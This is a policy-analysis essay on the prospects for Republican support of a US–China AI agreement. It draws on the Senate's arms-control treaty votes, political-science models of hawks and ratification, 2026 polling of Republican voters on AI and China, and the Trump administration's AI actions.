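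Less than four years after rejecting the test ban, the Senate unanimously approved a treaty with no verification of its own. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reports that it committed each country to deploy no more than 1,700 to 2,200 long-range nuclear warheads by the end of 2012, down from about 6,000. The treaty required neither country to destroy weapons or accept special monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*. The vote was 95 to 0, with support from all 48 Republicans who voted, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003). Much of the criticism during the debate came from Democrats.

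Inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, continued and gave Washington some information about Russian forces. But START I was due to expire in 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit applied, so nobody could count on its inspections to check compliance with that limit.

The two votes count against the claim that verification wins Republican votes. The Moscow Treaty had no sensors or inspectors and won every Republican vote, while the test ban treaty had both and won only four. This is probably because the Moscow Treaty required almost nothing of the United States. Bush had already announced cuts to the same level in November 2001, before the treaty existed. The United States could store the warheads it removed and withdraw on three months' notice, so it would have lost little by complying if Russia had cheated. Republican senators seem to want more verification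 when cheating would do more harm, and some also use it as an argument against treaties they dislike for other reasons. If so, a hotline for AI incidents could win their votes without inspectors, but a cap on training runs would need inspectors and might fail even with them.

### New START and its price

The next treaty was New START, which Barack Obama, a Democrat, signed with Russia in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. START I had expired the previous December, and American inspectors could not return to Russian nuclear sites without a new agreement.

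Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* reports that few people expected a fight over ratification. The military leadership, US allies and almost every former Republican secretary of state or defence endorsed the treaty. But Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the campaign against the test ban, and John McCain objected that it could restrict American missile defence and that Russia might not comply, according to BASIC's *US Senate Approves New START* (2010).

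Kyl also wanted money for the nuclear arsenal. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and officials flew out to discuss it with him. On 16 November, two weeks after Republicans gained six Senate seats, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived. A Senate aide told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up".

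Kyl never voted for the treaty, but Obama found other Republicans who would. On 20 December he wrote to senior members of the committee that controls spending, including the Republicans Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, to confirm that he would request the money. Both then announced their support. Alexander, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he was convinced that "Americans are safer and more secure" with the treaty, in a statement that Isaacs and Reif quote. Advocates of an AI agreement hope to hear the same argument from Republicans, but Alexander made it after a promise of new spending, so it is hard to know how much the argument itself influenced his decision.

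The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows 13 Republicans in favour and 26 against, with three not voting. Two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed the only available way to get inspectors back into Russia. The Washington Times (2010) noted that New START received fewer yes votes than any previously ratified treaty of its kind, and was the first arms agreement with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration to win Senate approval.

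### Why Republican support fell

The main nuclear and chemical weapons treaties that came to a vote between 1988 and 2010 are listed below.

| Treaty and year of vote | President who completed the negotiations | President at the vote | Inspections | Voting Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (R) | Reagan (R) | Yes | 91% |
| START I, 1992 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Yes | 88% (38 of 43) |
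| START II, 1996 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | Yes | At least 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | Yes | 53% (29 of 55) |
| Test ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | Clinton (D) | Yes | 7% (4 of 54) |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | G. W. Bush (R) | G. W. Bush (R) | No | 100% (48 of 48) |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | Obama (D) | Yes | 33% (13 of 39) |

The INF Treaty percentage is the same whichever party the two absent senators belonged to. The START II figure assumes the worst case, that all four opponents and all eight absentees were Republicans. The test ban count excludes Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who voted no during the few months when he was not a member of the Republican Party.

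The party of the president who negotiated a treaty is a better guide to Republican support than the treaty's date. Support did not fall steadily over time, since the unanimous vote came after the Senate rejected the test ban. Most Republicans who voted supported each of the five treaties completed by Republican presidents and opposed both completed by Democrats. But two Democratic treaties are a very small sample, and the test ban was unusual because it was permanent and hard to verify.

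Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why the president's reputation might matter even to a senator who is not being partisan. In their model, a politician's satisfaction depends on how much the country keeps for civilian use and how strong it is compared with its rival:

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on arms, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* measures how hawkish the politician is. Suppose the United States spends 15% and its rival 10%, and a treaty would cut these to 10% and 5%. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 scores 1.39 without the treaty, 1.50 if both countries comply and 1.35 if the rival cheats. So a hawk signs only after concluding that the rival will comply. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 scores 1.09 without the treaty, 1.17 if both comply and 1.10 if the rival cheats. The dove scores higher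 with the treaty in both cases, so senators can't infer from the dove's signature whether the rival can be trusted.

Senators who lack the president's information can take guidance from a hawkish colleague who specialises in defence. A president can win that colleague's endorsement with spending on something the treaty does not cover. If the specialist is hawkish enough, the endorsement persuades other senators even when they know about the spending. This extra spending is the "premium" in the paper's title. Kreps and colleagues compare George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Obama's New START, and Nixon's 1972 agreements with Carter's SALT II. In both pairs the Republican had no trouble in the Senate, while the Democrat had to offer large concessions. A Democratic president who wanted an AI treaty after 2029 would probably have to offer similar spending, perhaps on military AI or domestic chip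 production. That spending could speed up competition in areas the treaty did not cover, even as the treaty slowed it elsewhere.

Partisanship is another explanation. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) uses senators' voting records and finds that polarisation and electoral politics best explain the opposition to New START. It argues that holding the vote after the midterm elections but before the new Congress gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to vote yes. This account is hard to separate from the first one. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in the model, a senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves just like a more hawkish senator.

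The Senate's membership changed too. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of conditions went with support or opposition. It concludes that the strength of conservative treaty skeptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War. The departure of internationalists cannot explain the test ban's defeat, because Lugar, Collins, Warner and Olympia Snowe were all still there and voted no. Their departure matters more for an AI treaty, since only one of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, will sit in the new Senate. John Thune, the Republican leader, voted against New START.

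How far each treaty restricted the United States explains part of the pattern. The Moscow Treaty restricted it very little. New START went somewhat further, and many Republicans feared it would hamper missile defence. The test ban would have banned nuclear testing permanently. The quality of the inspections doesn't explain the pattern, because by that measure the Moscow Treaty should have had the least Republican support.

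Who negotiated the treaty and how much it restricted the United States seem to me to explain most of the difference in Republican support. If so, Trump's signature would help an AI agreement win Republican votes, but a limit on AI development would greatly reduce support. The evidence is also old. The last major arms treaty that a Republican president put to a vote was the Moscow Treaty, 23 years ago, and most of the senators who approved it have left the Senate. More recent votes show that some Republicans will support agreements negotiated by Democrats. In 2022, for example, 21 Republicans voted for the Kigali Amendment, which Obama's government had negotiated to phase down gases used in refrigeration.

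### The treaties that Republican presidents left

George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with Moscow on missile defence. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush wanted to defend the whole country against missiles from states such as North Korea, which the treaty prohibited. He did not base the decision on any Russian violation. In 2003, while debating the Moscow Treaty, the Senate voted 50 to 44 against an amendment that would have required its consent to any withdrawal, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6*.

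Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the United States left that August. The Obama administration had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and NATO agreed in 2018 that Russia was in violation. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so American intelligence found the missile by other means, but years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States met the detection half of the standard of effective verification but could not meet the other half, denying Russia the benefit of the violation.

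Trump and his advisers also complained that China had never joined the treaty. China had built a large force of land-based missiles of the kind the United States had given up. A US–China AI agreement would avoid this problem at first, since it would bind the two leading countries, but the same complaint could arise if laboratories in a third country caught up.

The third withdrawal, from the Open Skies Treaty, shows that Republicans do not always want more inspection. The treaty was almost entirely about verification, letting members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. The United States left in November 2020, six months after giving notice. The administration objected that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Some Republicans also objected to the reciprocity itself, complaining that Russian aircraft were photographing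 American infrastructure while the United States, which had better satellites, gained less from its own flights.

All three treaties allowed withdrawal, so Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt that even 93 Senate votes will make a treaty last.

### China and the end of New START

In his first term, Trump tried to replace two-way arms control with Russia with a three-way agreement that included China. In June 2020 his envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to join talks with Russia in Vienna. No Chinese delegation came, and Billingslea posted a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. China had about 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had roughly 6,000 each. A Chinese official said the next month that his country would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States and Russia then discussed a short extension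 of New START with a freeze on all warheads, but could not agree on how to verify the freeze. Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. The treaty's text allowed this, so the Senate did not have to vote.

The inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Days before the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump promised, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). He turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they negotiated, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China (Arms Control Association, 2026, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic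 for six months.

Since then the administration has talked to China more than its public statements suggest. American officials disclosed in September 2026 that they had been holding quiet talks with Beijing about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. CNN reported in October that the administration had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. If CNN's account of the administration's discussions is right, a Republican administration has at least considered letting Chinese visitors into some of the most sensitive places in the country.

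On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a declaration that Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration set no date and mentioned no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

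China could use the same argument to refuse a freeze on compute. Research on hawks points to the same difficulty. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) argues that elected hawks are good at winning domestic support for peace, but that a rival who does not face voters is more likely to make peace if he is a dove. Reagan and Gorbachev fit this pattern, as do the Israeli hawk Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Two cases cannot prove the theory, but Reagan's standing with conservatives was useful because Moscow was willing to offer him a good treaty.

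Trump also cannot assume that Democrats will supply most of the votes for an AI treaty with China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of betraying the country.

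## What surveys and experiments show about Republican voters

If Trump cannot count on Democrats, he will need the support of more Republican senators, who have to think about their primary voters. Most Republican voters want the government to keep AI under human control. In a May 2026 poll, 77% of Republican voters said they would support Trump negotiating AI rules with China, though the pollster had described a deal in which only China made concessions. When pollsters ask about working with other countries and don't mention Trump, Republican support falls to half or less.

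### Worry about AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, compared with 76% of Democrats. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The margin of error for the 669 Republicans and Republican-leaning adults was 4.7 points, so the true figure could be slightly under half. In a YouGov (2026) poll that began in late May, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly and 28% said the pace was about right. The two polls used different panels and wording, so the lower figure in September does not necessarily mean that Republicans had become less concerned over the summer.

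About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and the parties barely differed. They differed more on competing with countries such as China, which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider a high priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

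When asked to choose in a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred to develop AI carefully and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most Republicans still chose caution. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter regulation even when the pollsters warned that the United States might lose its lead as a result. People who would slow American companies at the risk of falling behind would probably favor an agreement that slows Chinese companies as well, provided they believe China would keep it.

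The most detailed Republican figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, about 339 of them Republicans, on 10 and 11 June. Among the Republicans, 83% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. The institute favours regulation, and it recruited its sample from people who volunteer for online surveys. It also asked respondents to agree or disagree with statements few people would dispute, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

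The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative because they offered an alternative. Among Republicans, 77% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. When the alternative was a ban on any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, 69% still preferred standards. Such a ban is the nearest domestic equivalent to a development limit, and only 21% of all voters chose it. Republicans who are worried about AI seem to want tests and rules more than a halt, which suggests they would be more likely to support a testing agreement than a cap on training.

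In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Only 17% of Republicans thought the United States was ahead of China, while 30% thought China was ahead, 20% thought the two were level, and the rest were unsure.

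Five in six Republicans do not believe, or do not know, that America is ahead of China in AI, so a freeze on compute at present levels is harder to sell as a way to preserve an American lead. Someone who thinks China is ahead might support a freeze because it would stop China from getting further ahead, or oppose it because it would make China's advantage permanent. Pew did not ask about a freeze, so the effect on support could go either way.

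Concern about AI may also affect how people vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This result gives politicians a reason to regulate AI at home, but it does not show whether voters would reward an agreement with Beijing.

### Support for a deal

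The most direct question about China came from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The pollsters surveyed 750 Republican voters between 8 and 10 May, with a margin of error of four points. They described Trump sitting down with China and said he could "force them to agree to American rules" on AI. As described, those rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure "that America, not China, sets the global standard". When asked whether they would support Trump in negotiating "this kind of agreement", 47% of respondents said they would strongly support him and 30% said somewhat, while 9% were opposed and 14% were not sure.

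The question made an agreement very easy to support, because the United States would give up nothing, no Chinese inspector would visit an American laboratory, and China would accept whatever it was told. The 77% therefore supported terms that Beijing would almost certainly refuse. Respondents had also just answered eight questions about AI risks and safeguards, two of which described Trump's own proposals or remarks. The group's press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco), summarised the result as support for Trump "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China", which leaves out the part about force.

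If many Republican voters objected to any deal with China on principle, more than 9% would probably have said they were opposed, however attractive the terms. A president who wanted a hotline, or a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, seems unlikely to face much opposition from these voters.

A week later, the Fox News pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The AI Policy Institute found that 49% of Republicans supported coordinating with allies on standards. These questions didn't mention Trump or a victory over China, and "other countries" may have made some people think of the United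 Nations. But if only about half of Republicans want to coordinate with allies, it is unlikely that many more would want to coordinate with a rival on equal terms.

In a University of Maryland survey about something closer to a use agreement, 75% of Republicans favoured a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

| Proposal | Republicans in favour | Poll |
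|---|---|---|
| Trump making China accept American AI rules | 77% | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | University of Maryland |
| Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 49% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Coordinating with other countries on AI rules | About 40% | Balara, May 2026 |

None of these questions mentioned a mutual pause or Chinese inspectors in American laboratories. A development limit would depend on those terms, so the polls are much weaker evidence of support for that kind of agreement than for milder ones.

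In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, which is associated with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 82% of Republicans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI, while 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States. Many of these voters would therefore slow AI down but doubt that China would do the same, and an agreement with good verification is meant for people who hold both views. But it is unclear whether ordinary voters would believe an official who told them that inspectors could catch a hidden training run.

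Voters who distrust China can also want Trump to make a deal with it. For its AI and China Survey, the conservative think tank American Compass (2026) had YouGov interview 1,000 voters in early May. It classed 39% of them as strong China hawks because they saw China as a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment in the United States, and wanted to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing, and 55% of these hawks said he should try to get a deal that increased economic cooperation. Only 24% wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

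This question was about trade, and not all the hawks were Republicans. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, in which 59% of Republicans favoured broad cuts in trade with China. Some voters may want less trade in general but also support any deal Trump negotiates. If so, they are judging Trump at least as much as the policy.

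Republicans look much less flexible on chips. In the American Compass survey, 67% of them wanted to prohibit any sale of AI chips to China, including older models. The AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour of export controls on AI, which restrict what American companies may sell to adversaries. China might well ask for looser controls in return for accepting a limit on AI. An American president who agreed would be weakening controls that Republican voters support in exchange for a Chinese promise that they distrust.

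### Does the word "security" help?

The AI Policy Institute asked about testing under two descriptions in its survey, which allows a rough comparison. Among Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 65% supported government testing of the most capable models for national security. Among Democrats, the figures were 72% and 56%.

| Description of the testing | Republicans | Democrats |
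|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Government national-security testing | 65% | 56% |

Republicans liked the security version no more than the other one, and Democrats liked it much less. That drop among Democrats produced the nine-point gap between the parties that makes the security version look more Republican. The comparison is imperfect because the proposals also differ in who does the testing, but it provides no evidence that Republicans need to hear the word "security" before they will accept a safety measure. If Democratic voters reacted to an agreement the same way, the label could even make a treaty harder to pass, because most of the 67 votes in the new Senate would have to come from Democrats.

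Trump's name may matter more. Americans for Responsible Innovation told its Republican sample that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. That is 12 points more than the AI Policy Institute found for national-security testing a month later. Part of the gap may come from differences in wording and in the samples, since the first poll excluded people who only lean Republican. But a Trump effect of about 12 points would not be surprising.

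Talking about security could also backfire. America's New Majority Project concluded from its poll that the prospect of China leading the world in AI "can soften support for restrictions" at home, although only a minority still favored rapid development. Presenting an AI agreement as a matter of national security reminds voters that China is a rival, and some may respond by wanting to race it.

Only an experiment could properly separate these effects. Researchers would describe the same US–China agreement to all respondents, but tell a random half that it protected national security and the other half that it made AI safer. They could also randomly vary what the agreement required, with inspections in both countries in some versions and none in others. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a US–China AI agreement.

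An experiment comparing two groups of Republicans would need far more of them than most polls include. When opinion is evenly divided, researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and about 1,570 in each to detect a five-point difference. Splitting the May poll's 750 Republicans in half would have put 375 in each group, just short of the number needed to detect a ten-point difference. The June poll, with 339 Republicans, would have been unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

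### Why a hawk may be more convincing

People often say that only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans could suspect him of being soft on it when he visited Beijing in 1972. A dove who made the same trip would have confirmed critics' belief that doves were soft on communism.

Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi turned the saying into a model in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Voters in the model do not know which policy suits the circumstances or exactly how ideological the politician in office is. The politician knows both but cannot simply tell them, because voters expect politicians to describe the world in a way that favours the policies those politicians already wanted.

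So voters draw conclusions from the choice itself, much as senators do in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Hawks don't usually propose agreements with rivals, and when one does, voters have more reason to infer that the situation requires it. The same policy can therefore be popular from one politician and unpopular from another. For this to work, voters must be fairly sure that the politician really is a hawk. Otherwise, they may decide that they had misjudged the politician and learn little about the policy.

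A small example, with made-up numbers, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI agreement with China would make the United States safer. The voter then learns that the president supports it. By Bayes' rule, the voter's new estimate is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the original 40%, *a* is the chance that this president would support a good agreement, and *b* is the chance that the same president would support a bad one.

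If a hawk would support 80% of good agreements and 10% of bad ones, the hawk's support would raise a voter's estimate of the chance that an agreement is good from 40% to 84%. If a dove would support 95% of good agreements and 60% of bad ones, the dove's support would raise that estimate only to 51%. The hawk's support is stronger evidence that an agreement is good because the hawk rejects far more of the bad ones, even though the dove supports more of the good ones.

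Trump may not count as a hawk in this sense. He has been harsh about China on trade, but he also likes to be known as a dealmaker, and a voter might suspect him of wanting an AI agreement to secure a trade deal or a successful summit. If the voter thinks he would support half of all bad agreements, his support raises the estimate only to 52%, about as much as the dove's. In the model, a president's support is more persuasive when voters believe he would turn down a bad deal, and harsh language is only partial evidence that he would.

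Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) considers the political risk a leader takes by publicly making a concession that an adversary might exploit. If the adversary cheats, voters who already thought the leader too trusting will see this as proof. A hawk starts with more credibility to absorb the damage and can more plausibly promise to retaliate. Doves therefore have a political reason to avoid overtures they sincerely believe in. An AI agreement would carry this risk for years, since American intelligence might discover a secret Chinese training run long after the signing.

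### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested these ideas on the public in a series of survey experiments, reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Americans read about a fictional president dealing with a foreign rival. Some read that the president was a hawk and others that the president was a dove, and the president either tried to improve relations or did not. Because these descriptions were assigned at random, differences between the groups' answers could be attributed to them.

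The hawk did have an advantage. Respondents were more confident that conciliation was wise when a hawk attempted it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's argument predicts. They were also more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which most people consider a good thing in a president, while they still saw a conciliatory dove as a dove. The hawk kept the advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed. This last result matters most for a deal with China, because it suggests that a hawkish president would suffer less if Beijing cheated.

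These effects explain why voters in general might trust a hawk, but Republicans may adopt a position simply because Trump holds it. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. They told some respondents that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. Strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump, and those who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so.

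Either explanation would help Trump with his own party, but they imply different reactions from everyone else. If voters treat a hawk's signature as information about the deal, then Democrats and independents should be reassured too, and a hawkish Democratic president could have the same success later. If Republicans are just following Trump, Democrats might become less supportive, and Republican support could disappear when he leaves office or changes his mind. An agreement that has to last beyond January 2029 needs the first kind of support much more than the second.

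Republican opinion on AI is unsettled enough for a leader to shape. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure. As their own priority, 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation, but they disagreed about Trump's, with 42% thinking he put innovation first and 28% thinking he put safety first.

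Because so many Republicans are undecided, Trump could probably persuade much of his party to accept an agreement by explaining and defending it. Opponents could also sway undecided voters. Someone who has never thought about compute limits can sincerely tell a pollster they support an agreement, then oppose it a month later after seeing a few television ads about Chinese inspectors in Texas.

The experiments on hawks do not reproduce that kind of campaign. Respondents typically read a short description of a president and give an opinion without hearing from opponents. In a real debate, a Republican senator with a tough record on China might denounce the deal the same evening. In the Bayesian example, a hawkish president's support raised the voter's estimate that the agreement is good to 84%. Suppose a hawkish senator, whose judgement is independent of the president's, would oppose half of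 all good agreements and 95% of bad ones. The senator's opposition would lower the estimate to 74%. If the senator would oppose only 20% of good agreements, and still 95% of bad ones, the estimate would fall to 53%. The opponents who could do the most harm are therefore respected hawks who have supported earlier deals, rather than people who oppose every deal with Beijing.

These experiments also have the weakness of using fictional presidents. Researchers do this so that respondents judge the hawkishness and not the person. But respondents have little reason to feel strongly about a president described in a short paragraph, while almost everyone has an opinion of Trump. Quinnipiac found that 34% of registered voters approved of his policy towards China and 53% disapproved, so many people outside his party would probably discount what he said before considering whether he was acting out of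 character.

Unlike voters, a senator can read classified assessments, question the negotiators and bargain for something in return, so the president's reputation is only part of what the senator considers. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's comparison of arms control treaties is better evidence about senators, and it found that hawkish presidents had an easier time with the Senate. But the comparison covers only a handful of treaties, and the hawkish presidents were also Republicans.

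Public support has not been enough in the past to win over most Republican senators. In November 2010, a CNN poll found that about three-quarters of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify New START. The next month, two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it.

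## What the Trump administration has said and done about AI and China

The Trump administration has opposed international rules for AI since its first weeks in office. But in 2026 it reached two understandings about AI with China, and in June it forced an American company to withdraw its most advanced models for almost three weeks. Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", but he agreed with Xi that AI should not take major military actions by itself. Republicans who look to him for guidance on an agreement can find statements that support almost any position, so his officials' actions are better evidence of what he would sign.

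### Speeches and chip sales in 2025

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian states on AI. China and dozens of other countries signed the summit's declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

Vance was less categorical in May, when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. His objection was more about whether China would also stop, and whether the US could verify it, than about limits themselves, so good evidence that China had stopped could in principle answer it. His opinion matters because he is a likely presidential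 candidate in 2028 and could inherit any agreement Trump signs.

In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security. Joe Biden's administration had set up the institute to test frontier models, and much of that work continued, including tests for whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Trump administration was evidently willing to accept safety testing under a different name and with a narrower purpose.

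The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about winning a race with China. It told officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI governance. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it called for research on controlling such systems. The plan recommended exploring chips that can confirm their own location, to help catch smugglers. An agreement to limit compute might need similar technology, though the plan recommended it to keep chips out of China.

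Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on such weapons, by developing an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The convention has never had inspections, and in 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added them. Trump gave few details and proposed no limits on AI, but he did endorse international verification.

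The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Both men could be sincere, because a system that used AI to watch other countries' biologists would not necessarily give foreigners any authority over American AI companies.

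The administration was much less consistent about selling chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls. In July it reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

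China has so far bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips. By the time of the May 2026 summit, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times. Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was urging companies to use Chinese chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent still spoke of "a paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. If Beijing does not much want the H200, Trump cannot expect to get much for it in a negotiation about AI. Many Republicans are wary of a limit because the United States has an advantage in compute, and selling the chips anyway would reduce that advantage.

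### The Beijing summit and the June restrictions

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so in nine years. He and Xi agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Biden's officials had held one round of talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, so a Republican administration was reviving a dialogue that a Democratic one had started.

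Bessent reportedly named the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI as subjects for the talks. Runaway AI is close to loss of control, so his remark matters for the premise that some dangers remain even if America leads. The two risks call for different agreements. Governments can respond to weaponisation with promises about how they use AI, but such promises do little good if a developer can no longer control its model.

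Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the summit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US–China dialogue. The American specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious about what the new channels could achieve. Former US officials told Chow that Washington could use talks to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A senator could accept this more hawkish argument without trusting Beijing. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same things about the United States, which may limit how much either side reveals.

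The administration's strongest measures that summer concerned American companies. In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication about national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice.

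These restrictions are some of the best evidence about the administration's attitude to limits on AI, although they were not part of an agreement with China. Officials who had mocked regulation for a year and a half were willing to keep finished American models off the market when they saw a security reason. The restrictions were temporary and applied to release rather than training, so they do not show that Trump would accept a limit on development. They also left the decision entirely to American officials, whereas an agreement would give Beijing some say.

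Early access could eventually make a testing agreement easier, because a government has to know what its own laboratories have built before it can share any results. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing framework worked. That secrecy could make an agreement harder, because the administration would have to tell Chinese officials more than it had told Americans.

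### The September summit

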